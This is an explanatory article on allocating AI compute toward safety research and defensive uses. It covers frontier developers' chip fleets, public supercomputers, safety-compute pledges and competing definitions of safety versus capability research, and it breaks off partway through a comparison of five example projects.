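# Allocating compute toward AI safety research and defensive uses

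## What it means to steer compute toward safety and defence

Compute is the processing power developers use to train, test and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and demand for it exceeds supply, so whoever controls the chips can influence which AI projects go ahead. Various proposals would use that influence to favour safety research and defensive uses of AI. Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Defensive uses protect against attack or disease, for instance by fixing flaws in software or developing vaccines. Favouring this work would often leave less compute for capability research, which makes models more able in general.

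### Compute and its units

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, and their behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a developer feeds data through the network and adjusts those numbers to improve the outputs. Inference means running a trained model, as when a chatbot answers a question. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues say that training takes more compute than any other stage of building a model, but that most of the world's AI compute goes to inference, since one trained model may answer millions of requests. Amazon's cloud business estimated that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload.

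Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, divide their compute differently. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI also estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Much of the compute that a developer could redirect is therefore spread across many experiments, which makes it easier to divide than compute used for one giant run.

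Compute is usually allocated in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip on which most AI work runs.) A researcher with 168,000 GPU-hours can keep 1,000 chips busy for a week. Newer chips do more computation per hour, so analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents, or H100e, based on Nvidia's H100 chip. A chip with twice the rated speed of an H100 counts as two. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers total their GPU-hours in such a unit, whether the chips come from Nvidia, Google or Amazon. The conversion is rough, because memory and the speed of connections between chips also affect what a cluster can do. A developer with a million H100e could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

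### Three uses for the same chips

A frontier developer has three main uses for its compute, which Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats as competitors for a single stock. It can serve customers, which is inference. It can do capability research, training stronger models and testing better methods. Or it can do safety research. Under that name *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes the testing and evaluation of models, interpretability, which studies their inner workings, and alignment, which tries to give them the aims that their developers had in mind. If *x*, *s* and *i* are the shares of compute in capability research, safety research and customer inference, then

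*x* + *s* + *i* = 1,

and every point added to *s* must come out of *x* or *i*. Gan's reference scenario sets the shares at 50, 5 and 45 per cent. Compute in that scenario doubles every six months, so a constant 5 per cent buys twice as much safety research after half a year.

A "safety share" can be a share of all compute or of research compute alone. Gan's 5 per cent is a share of all compute, equivalent to about 9 per cent of research compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

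In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". The company decides how much of that pool goes to customers, to its own staff's use of its models, and to researching and building new ones. Anthropic also warns in the filing that leased or dedicated infrastructure may suit its needs poorly if those needs change, so its compute is not perfectly interchangeable between uses.

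The three-way division also leaves out idle chips and the classifiers that screen customers' requests for misuse, which Dean and Larsen count separately. Defensive use has no category of its own. Developers count a hospital or security team that runs a commercial model to patch its software as a customer, so a rule that moved compute from customers to safety research could take some of it from defenders.

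### Allocation as a policy tool

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, distinguish three ways that control over compute can help a government or other authority. Visibility is knowing who is building what, and enforcement is responding when somebody breaks a rule. This section concerns the third, allocation, which means changing which actors and projects have AI capabilities. A policymaker works out who is more likely to use AI in ways it favours, then shifts compute toward them or away from others. Sastry and colleagues use "policymaker" for decision-makers in companies as well as governments.

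*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists four possible aims for allocating compute: advancing beneficial AI ahead of harmful AI, spreading access within and between countries, changing the overall pace of progress, and pooling resources in a joint project. Steering compute toward safety and defence belongs to the first, although taking that compute from capability research will also affect the pace of progress. The paper presents these aims as options, and its authors disagree about which would be desirable.

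Sastry and colleagues think compute can be steered because it differs from the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. Those are information, which people can copy at almost no cost after publication; the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Computing power that one user is consuming is unavailable to others, and whoever possesses a chip can deny other people access to it. Allocation depends chiefly on this ability to exclude others. Large AI clusters are also hard to hide, because they contain tens of thousands of chips and use as much electricity as a town, and anyone with access can count the chips and look up their specifications. The supply chain is narrow too. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, on lithography machines that only ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre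 GPU designs when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists concentration among the useful properties of compute, but it means that only a few companies currently have the computing power. This concentration among users is closer to the problem that allocation is supposed to correct, whereas concentration among suppliers gives an allocator a convenient place to act.

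The main reason for a funder to give compute rather than money is that compute is scarce. Academic and nonprofit projects often struggle to outbid richer users for it, and even companies with budgets in the billions have had to wait months or years for large orders. However, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, many economists prefer cash transfers to transfers in kind because recipients know best what they lack.

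Controlling chips determines who gets compute, but not how they use it. A data-centre operator may be able to distinguish training from inference, since inference needs constant internet traffic to reach customers. Gan notes that safety research is harder to tell from capability research. Both consist of training and running models, often the same ones.

### Differential technological development

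Most of these proposals draw on thinking that is older than the current AI industry. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that with some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But he thought people have some control over how fast technologies develop, and potentially over the order in which they arrive. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect people from the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He classed developments that advance offence and defence equally as neutral from a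 security perspective, with some exceptions for countries that "we identify as responsible".

Bostrom also put superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point, and that an early superintelligence could help with other threats such as nanotechnology. So the principle alone gives no reason to favour safety research over capability research. Favouring safety research also requires the judgment that more capable AI is, for now, a source of danger and that safety research is a remedy for it.

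Two decades later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues applied the idea to whole portfolios of technologies in *Differential technology development* (2022). They proposed delaying or halting technologies that increase a specific risk and advancing those that reduce it, which they divided into safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Sandberg, a co-author, gives everyday examples in a chapter also titled *Differential Technology Development*. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does with a fossil-fuel power station. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the risky technology, like seat belts and airbags. Substitutes provide the same benefit at less risk, like clean energy. Under this scheme, alignment research is a safety technology, while software patches and vaccines are defensive ones.

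The approach works only if somebody can both predict what a technology will do and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg considers success less likely with general-purpose technologies, a category that includes AI, because their effects are mixed and hard to predict. He still regards alignment as a very clear case for the approach, because disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before a method of making it safe. He adds that speeding up protective work tends to meet less resistance than banning dangerous work, except where one side's gain is another's loss. That exception applies to a developer whose chips are all in use, since any compute given to safety has to be taken from other work.

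Sastry and colleagues add a reason to act early. Better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the cost of any given capability, so some dangerous capabilities may eventually need so little compute that nobody can sensibly regulate it. One response is to use large clusters, which authorities can still govern, for cyberdefence and biodefence before that happens.

### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case for steering compute runs as follows. It needs all four premises, and people who grant some of them doubt others.

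1. **Markets supply too little safety and defence.** Sastry and colleagues argue that markets create large benefits for consumers but undervalue public goods, and Bostrom classes the reduction of existential risk as a global public good, one that protects people whether or not they paid for it. This is the least contested premise in principle. Its extent is less clear, since a bank will pay for cyberdefence and a developer whose models misbehave may lose customers.

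2. **Lack of compute holds this work back.** Some safety research needs a great deal of compute, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, either for experiments ahead of time or while a model is running, for example to monitor it better. How much of the field fits that description is in dispute. Sastry and colleagues caution that extra compute also requires skilled people to use it. Where people or good ideas are the scarcer input, more chips will change little.

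3. **Somebody can direct compute to this work.** Control over chips is enough to choose the recipient, and the dispute is about purpose. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects regulators to have great difficulty separating safety from capability research, partly because companies know more than regulators do. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a definition for regulators and concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect measure. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. There is also the possibility of displacement: a laboratory that receives free GPU-hours may stop buying hours it would have used for the same purpose, and spend the savings elsewhere.

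4. **The directed compute helps safety and defence more than it helps capabilities.** Safety research can have a spillover, a gain in capability as a side effect. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project thinks most research will probably be a mixture of the two. If the same GPU-hours advanced both equally, they would be neutral in Bostrom's sense, and steering them would achieve nothing differential. This premise is the most heavily disputed, all the more so because frontier developers have far more compute for capability research than outside researchers have for anything.

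### Who can allocate

Four groups can act on the argument, and each controls compute at a different stage between the manufacture of chips and their use in experiments.

| Who | Compute within reach | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Public supercomputers; private compute, through law | Free or subsidised machine time, cloud credits, conditions on subsidies, mandatory minimum shares for safety research |
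| Research funders | What they buy or rent | Compute grants, clusters for grantees |
| Chipmakers and cloud firms | Chips awaiting sale; data centres for rent | Donated or discounted hours, reserved capacity, earlier delivery |
| Frontier developers | Chips they own or rent | Internal safety shares, donated compute, access to models for evaluators and defenders, audited disclosure |

The most visible schemes are the public computing programmes for AI research run by the United States, Britain and the European Union. The American and British programmes explicitly aim to narrow the gap between industry and everyone else, which is a broader goal than safety. The International Center for Future Generations, a European think tank, recommends that the EU's supercomputing programme stop trying to train competitive general models from scratch and use its machines for, among other things, compute-intensive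 research on the safety and control of advanced AI. A government without its own machines can buy cloud credits. Sastry and colleagues think credits are quicker to administer than a new public facility but would strengthen the largest cloud companies.

Governments could also regulate how private companies use their compute. The AI Futures Project proposes that US law require frontier developers to devote a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25 per cent, to safety research whose results they publish, or to donate that share to outside safety nonprofits. Funders and cloud firms have no such power over other organisations' chips, but they can act without legislation, as can developers. Only developers can reassign a running cluster from one experiment to another the same day.

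Outsiders cannot easily check how a developer allocates its compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that third-party auditors verify the reports. Anthropic has begun to publish such figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among three measurements of its own work, and Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor these measurements from inside the company.

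The developers also have limited control over compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so those companies could have a role in any scheme. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the five best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

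## How much compute safety researchers and frontier developers have

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to computing power equivalent to about 1.74 million H100 chips. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit that lends a cluster to outside safety researchers, has the equivalent of about 25. These are extremes, and both figures are conversions, OpenAI's from electrical power and CAIS's from an older model of chip. No reasonable change to the conversions would close the gap, but they affect estimates of how much a particular grant, or a change in a developer's priorities, would add to safety research.

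### What the developers use

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) provides the most detailed public estimates of developers' compute, covering five companies. Epoch AI converts every chip to H100 equivalents (H100e) using its rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI work. An H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion of these operations per second. The estimates include the compute each developer uses for research, training and inference, regardless of who owns the chips, and exclude chips that a parent company rents to others.

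| Developer | H100e, end of 2024 | H100e, end of 2025 | 90 per cent range for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000 to 787,000 |

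The estimate for OpenAI is based on the power capacity of its data centres, which the company disclosed was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so one megawatt can run about 690 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so one megawatt yields about 1,210 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, with a delay for installation, which gives roughly 890 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying that by 1,950 megawatts, the disclosed capacity after small adjustments, gives 1.74 million H100e.

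The other route is spending. A chip that someone rents all year runs for 8,760 hours, so

H100e = annual spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760).

Epoch AI used this method for Anthropic's 2024 fleet. It estimated that by the end of 2024 Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and paying about $1.95 per H100e-hour, which gives 209,000 H100e. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the spending method gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the result from power. For the end of 2024, however, the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method gives 384,000, so two sensible methods can differ by about a third even for the developer that has disclosed the most.

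The other companies' figures are less certain. Anthropic's relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, its rival, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Rapid growth late in the year or cheaper chips could explain the difference. Two large Amazon data centres provide a separate check. They probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Amazon's own chips, and Anthropic also rents Google and Nvidia chips elsewhere, so a total above 1 million H100e is plausible.

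Epoch AI calculated DeepMind's compute from the roughly 5 million H100 equivalents that Google owned. It estimated that 69 per cent were operating and assigned 46 per cent of those to DeepMind, though it considers any share from a third to two-thirds possible. The figure for Meta involves a similar guess about how many chips are used for frontier AI rather than for selecting posts and advertisements on Meta's social networks.

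Developers may not be able to redirect all the compute in the table. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic includes the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve Anthropic's models to their own customers, which make up roughly a tenth of the total. Its estimate for OpenAI probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models in the same way, which might increase OpenAI's fleet by as much as a quarter. Both developers may be unable to move these chips to research. A rule that set aside a percentage of a developer's compute would have to specify whether they count.

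The figures are also almost a year old, and the industry changes quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, an annual rate of just under $40 billion, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At $2 to $3 per H100e-hour, $40 billion would rent 1.5 to 2.3 million H100e for a year, and more if Anthropic's older contracts have lower prices. Anthropic got part of its new capacity from a competitor, SpaceX, agreeing in May 2026 to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company's compute bill for 2026 will be $50 billion, about three times the previous year's. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple over the year, which would take it past 5 million H100e.

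### The developers' share of the world's AI compute

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some of those chips were still in storage or awaiting installation. About 16 million H100e were working by then if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two.

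The five central estimates in the table add up to 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of 16 million. If we assume a two-quarter delay, which would also shrink the working fleets of Google and Meta, the five developers' share rises to roughly 47 per cent. Both figures are consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, but a small error in the second could put their share above half.

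Frontier developers probably did not use most of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, contrary to the common claim that they control most of it, and they owned even less than they used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, with Google alone holding about a quarter. Google and Meta have their own frontier laboratories, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent their compute and own almost none.

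Each frontier developer has vastly more compute than any outside safety group. A funder could rent chips for safety research from the supply that frontier developers don't use. Most of those chips are already running recommendation systems, smaller companies' language models, or models for biology, robotics and image generation, so a funder would have to outbid other users. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30 per cent since the start of the year.

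The developers' share will probably grow. On the central estimates, the five together had about four times as much compute at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, while the world's stock roughly tripled. The 2024 figures for DeepMind and Meta are little better than guesses, but evidence from 2026 also suggests that the share of the two largest independent developers is growing. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. World capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a faster average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a similar pace to Li's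 figure.

Differences of this size compound quickly. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their share after *t* years is then

20 per cent × (4/3)^*t*,

which is about 41 per cent after two and a half years and over 80 per cent after five. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, expects it to happen sooner. He forecasts that the two companies will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, as 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), a Chinese financial news site, reports. His reasoning is that they will take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and that new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so half of the new capacity will outweigh all of the old.

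Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth in compute from that point would require investment to more than double every year. The developers' growth would have to slow unless AI greatly sped up growth across the whole economy. By then, a much smaller share of the chip market would be left for funders looking outside the frontier companies.

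### Public supercomputers

The largest machines open to outside researchers are public supercomputers. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the main machine of Britain's AI Research Resource, opened in 2025 with 5,448 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. Each contains a processor with the same 8-bit rating as an H100, so the machine amounts to about 5,400 H100e, or 0.3 per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of that year. JUPITER in Germany, the European Union's largest, has about 24,000 of the same chips, or 1.4 per cent of OpenAI's fleet.

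The American programme, the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), is harder to express as one number because it connects researchers to hardware that other organisations run. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a guide for researchers at the University of California, Riverside, recommends the pilot for training jobs that need hundreds of H100s or A100s (the H100's predecessor). A project of that size would be large for most universities. Carnegie Mellon University's entire cluster has 296 H100s. According to CMU's *Frequently Asked Questions*, 256 of them form a partition for large-scale projects, which researchers apply for through proposals, and the remaining 40 are for other fields.

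These are total capacities, and safety research receives only part of them. JUPITER serves European science in general, and some of Isambard-AI's time goes to companies building more capable AI. NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* names four startups among the recipients, including Cosine, which is training a large model for writing software, and Cursive, which is building self-improving AI systems. Cosine's chief executive told NVIDIA that the company already had the people and the data but had never had this much compute. If safety projects received a tenth of Isambard-AI's time (an assumption for scale, not an estimate), they would have about 545 H100e between them, rather than the full 5,400.

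Chip counts can also understate what outsiders have. The NAIRR pilot offers credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models over the internet. Experiments run with these credits use the developers' inference chips, which aren't counted in any academic cluster's capacity. Credits alone don't allow experiments that require changing a model's training or examining its inner workings, unless the developer provides that access too.

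### A pledge and a cluster for safety research

Compute meant specifically for safety comes in much smaller amounts. The largest recent offer is NVIDIA's promise of $250 million in compute over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. It was not yet a contract when Dina (2026) reported on it in October in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*. At $2 per H100-hour, $50 million a year buys 25 million hours, enough to run about 2,850 H100s all year. At $3, it buys enough for about 1,900.

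Recent prices are mostly toward the upper end of that range. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for mid-October, one from completed rentals at specialist cloud companies and one from advertised rates. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a reading for 28 November.

| Price per H100-hour | Basis | H100e that $50 million runs for a year | Share of OpenAI's end-2025 fleet |
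|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | Low assumption | 2,850 | 0.16 per cent |
| $2.74 | Completed rentals, mid-October 2026 | 2,080 | 0.12 per cent |
| $2.95 | Implied rental price, 28 November 2026 | 1,930 | 0.11 per cent |
| $3.53 | Median advertised rate, mid-October 2026 | 1,620 | 0.09 per cent |

The calculation assumes that NVIDIA spreads the compute evenly over the five years, that the chips are always in use, and that the pledge's dollar value reflects what a customer would pay. The last assumption is the weakest, because NVIDIA valued its own donation. The result also depends on the choice of chip. At November's price of $9.52 an hour for a B200, a Blackwell chip closely related to the GB200, $50 million would run 600 of them for a year. That is about 1,500 H100e if a B200 counts as much as a GB200. The last column compares a future donation with OpenAI's past fleet. If OpenAI's compute triples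 in 2026, every percentage in that column falls by two-thirds.

The Center for AI Safety's cluster now has 80 A100s. Nvidia rates the A100 at 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 624 ÷ 1,979 is about 0.315, so

80 × 0.315 ≈ 25 H100e.

OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 70,000 times as large as CAIS's current cluster. In 2025, CAIS's *Compute Cluster* page listed 256 A100s, or about 81 H100e. The cluster has since shrunk by more than two-thirds, while the developers' fleets have multiplied.

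Even the figure of 25 may make the older chips look better than they are, because rated speed is a poor guide to how well a chip runs AI agents. Li estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Researchers with A100s have missed that improvement, which matters more as more safety experiments involve agents working on long tasks.

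### Safety research inside a developer

Outside groups do only part of the world's safety research. To estimate how much compute a developer's own safety researchers have, take a fleet of 1.2 million H100e, roughly Anthropic's at the end of 2025. Suppose that half of it does research and development, and that 6 per cent of that half goes to safety, the figure Anthropic gave for one week in July 2026. Then

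1,200,000 × 0.5 × 0.06 = 36,000 H100e.

The other 564,000 H100e of research compute would be available for capability research and other development.

Each input to the estimate of 36,000 is uncertain. Epoch AI's range for the fleet alone would put the result anywhere between about 25,000 and 52,000. The one-half share comes from how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2025. Anthropic probably devoted more than half of its own to research and training that year, which would raise the result. The 6 per cent describes a week in the middle of 2026, after the fleet had grown, which would raise it too. For that week, 36,000 is more likely too low than too high, though a single week may be unrepresentative.

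Thirty-six thousand H100e is about 19 times what the NVIDIA pledge would supply at November's price, and more than Isambard-AI and JUPITER have combined, across all the fields of research they serve. Renting that much at $2.95 per H100e per hour would cost about $930 million a year, nearly four times the five-year pledge's total value.

A small change in how a developer allocates its own compute can therefore add more safety compute than a large outside donation. If Anthropic raised its safety share from 6 to 7 per cent of research compute, that would add 6,000 H100e, about three times the NVIDIA pledge. Relabelling 1 per cent of existing research as safety would produce the same increase on paper without reallocating any compute.

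## Deciding which research counts as safety research

Anthropic's figure of 6 per cent depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work, and every scheme for steering compute depends on a similar judgment. A grant programme has to decide which applicants qualify. A law that sets a minimum safety share has to define what counts toward it, and a cap on capability research needs a definition of what it covers. Whoever applies the definition may wrongly count capability work as safety work or wrongly exclude safety work.

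### What each error costs

Under the AI Futures Project's proposed law, developers would eventually use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for capability research. If a fifth of the safety allocation were really capability research, a developer would spend 10 per cent of its compute on capability research, twice what the law intended, while appearing to meet both minimums. Genuine safety research could have a similar effect if its results also helped to improve capabilities. When the AI Futures Project modelled its policy, it assumed that this spillover would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 per cent of compute on capability research.

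Spillover from safety research to capability also matters in Gan's economic model of a regulated developer. Among the fixed safety shares that Gan tested, committing to one before anyone knows how well safety research will work does little harm, unless that research also advances capability. So a regulator in that model can set the share early, but only if the definition of safety research keeps spillover low.

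Excluding safety work does a different kind of harm. A safety project that an auditor classifies as capability research has to compete with training runs for the last 5 per cent of compute, and a developer under commercial pressure will probably drop it first. The excluded projects may include some of the most useful, because a method that works well on a developer's best model often interests the people trying to improve that model.

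A donor with a small compute cluster can define safety research broadly, while a regulator overseeing a million chips has good reason to be stricter. If researchers spent a whole year of the CAIS cluster on capability research, they would hardly advance the frontier unless they published an idea that the large developers took up. But a safety researcher whom CAIS turns away may have no other source of compute. The donor should therefore worry more about supporting weak projects than about advancing capabilities.

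### Defining by topic, aim or effect

The simplest definition is a list of topics. CAIS reserves its cluster for people "working on the safety of machine learning systems" and refers them to a paper and a course for a "non-exhaustive list of topics". Researchers in other areas can apply if they justify their work's impact on safety. In 2025 CAIS accepted new outside applications only from researchers who already had AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, so that funder had already done much of the selection.

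A reviewer can apply a topic list quickly by recognising a project's subject, but projects on the same subject can have very different effects. CAIS has supported an attack that bypassed GPT-4's safety guardrails, methods for detecting Android malware, and a study that found that language models trained on "A is B" do not automatically learn that B is A. That study exposed a weakness in how models generalise, and fixing it would make a model more capable.

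Other schemes judge a project by its aim. The American AI company Thinking Machines offers researchers access to models and support for up to six months. The first criterion in its *Safety Research Grants* is "How directly does the proposal address important problems in model safety". The other criteria are feasibility, whether an evaluation measures what its designers claim, and how simple and general the method is. None of the criteria concerns the effect on capabilities, and a capability team could easily adopt a simple, general method.

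The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also defines its field by aim. Its Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million with government, industry and philanthropic backers, describes alignment as developing "AI systems that operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". This definition can include ideas that a list of topics would miss, and the fund seeks contributions from fields as different as cognitive science and information theory. But it could also describe much ordinary product development, since companies want models that do what their customers ask. Applicants also write their own statements of aim, so they can easily adjust them.

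The third approach classifies research by its likely effect on capabilities, regardless of its subject or purpose. Dean and Larsen count compute as capability compute if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if the same work improves safety. An applicant cannot satisfy this rule by retitling a project, but somebody has to predict the results of research that nobody has done yet.

An effect test could instead accept work that advances safety more than capabilities. This is closer to the principle of differential technological development, under which a large gain in safety can justify a small gain in capability. But the test would require estimating both effects, and researchers have no common unit for them.

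### Westover and Sheffield's classification

Westover and Sheffield wrote their definition of "capabilities activities" for laws or voluntary commitments that limit how much compute AI companies use to improve their models. Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for it:

1. Substantially restricting the compute spent on these activities should substantially slow AI progress.
2. This should remain true when companies adjust or redescribe their activities to avoid the label.
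3. The classification should be fairly simple to apply, so that reasonable experts largely agree on where an activity belongs.

The third requirement is only that people agree on what kind of work a project is. Westover and Sheffield accept that people will often disagree about whether the work will succeed. For example, two experts might disagree about whether a new way of filtering training data will improve the next model, but still agree that it is work on training data.

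Counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity is a very simple definition that meets all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield think a more complicated definition could be worthwhile because it would let companies use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because it would leave room for outside access to models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do. So they look for kinds of work that can be excluded from the capabilities total without making the total easy to evade.

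Narrow safety activities are one such exemption. The category has to be narrow because a company could otherwise describe much of its work on a model's behaviour as safety research, including work that mainly makes the model more useful. Westover and Sheffield are willing to remove this exemption if auditors find the definition too hard to apply. Removing it would make evasion harder, but it would also put safety research under the same cap as capability research. The cap could still slow a developer down, but it would no longer steer compute toward safety.

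**Narrow product development** is the other exemption they would consider removing. Building a better phone app, for example, plausibly changes a product without changing what the underlying model can do. Training the model to write better software is harder to exempt, since the improved model can also write software for the developer's own research. Removing this exemption would undermine the scheme's purpose less, because customers could keep using existing models while product work came under the cap.

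**Activities that use little compute** could be classified either way. Westover and Sheffield consider the choice unimportant, since a tiny number of GPU-hours hardly changes the total. However, an idea tested on a few chips may later improve an enormous training run. A cap on compute partly addresses this concern, because it would also apply to that run. The cap is less effective against an idea that reduces the compute each run needs, which would let a developer achieve more with the same allowance.

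In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research go uncounted. This is sensible when the capability allowance is only a few per cent, because even a small uncounted amount would be large relative to the allowance. A grant programme that copied the rule would turn away ambiguous safety projects and gain little in return.

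### Counting any positive effect on capabilities

Dean and Larsen's rule seems even stricter. Taken literally, it would classify most safety research as capability research, since almost any better understanding of a model could help somebody improve it. But the rest of their proposal is more lenient. They define non-capabilities research as work with "minimal" side effects on capabilities, and when they divide up a company's internal use of its models, they count any use without "significant" side effects as safety. They also say that the exact definition matters little so long as companies cannot use exempt compute in ways with "large" effects.

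These words set different thresholds. A project that makes training 1 per cent more efficient has a positive effect, arguably a minimal one, and certainly not a large one, so an auditor could put it in either category and cite the proposal in support. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that there are many edge cases and that a crisp definition is difficult.

In practice, Dean and Larsen's rule may therefore give results close to Westover and Sheffield's. The more important difference is what an auditor has to judge. Westover and Sheffield sort work by the kind of activity, which an auditor can often recognise from the code and data, whereas Dean and Larsen sort it by its consequences, which can't be read from a log. An auditor using Dean and Larsen's rule can catch a capability project that looks like safety research, but only if the auditor understands the research well enough to predict its effects.

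An effect test also fails to check whether research is relevant to safety, and tightening the threshold would not fix this. In summarising their proposal, Dean and Larsen treat safety research and non-capabilities research as the same thing, but a survey of why people use chatbots might advance neither capabilities nor safety. This doesn't matter much for a cap. A minimum safety share, however, would need a further test of relevance, or a company could fill its quota with research that does nothing for safety.

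### Five projects under four rules

The rules differ most clearly when applied to particular projects. The comparison assumes that all five projects below run on a frontier developer's compute, so that each rule could apply. The verdicts are inferred from the wording of the rules, except for Dean and Larsen's verdict on misuse classifiers, which they put in a separate category.

| Project | CAIS (topic) | Thinking Machines (aim) | Westover and Sheffield (activity) | Dean and Larsen (effect) |
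|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of an open model | Safety | Safety | Probably safety | Safety if the findings do little to improve models |
| Training on human feedback | Safety | Safety if the proposal addresses a safety problem | Probably capability | Capability |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Safety | Safety | Probably safety, but doubtful if it trains the model | Safety if it does little to improve models |
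| Misuse classifier | Safety | Safety | Probably safety | Separate category |
| AI agents doing alignment research | Safety | Safety | Doubtful | Depends on what the agents produce |

**Interpretability of an open model.** Researchers might search a model that anyone can download for patterns in its internal activity that accompany false statements. This is a standard research topic with a clear safety aim. The same technique might also reveal why the model makes arithmetic mistakes, which would help a developer correct them. That possibility counts against the project if the test rules out "any positive effect", but the project probably passes if "minimal" effects are allowed. If the experiment needs only a few GPU-hours, Westover and Sheffield would not care much how it is classified.

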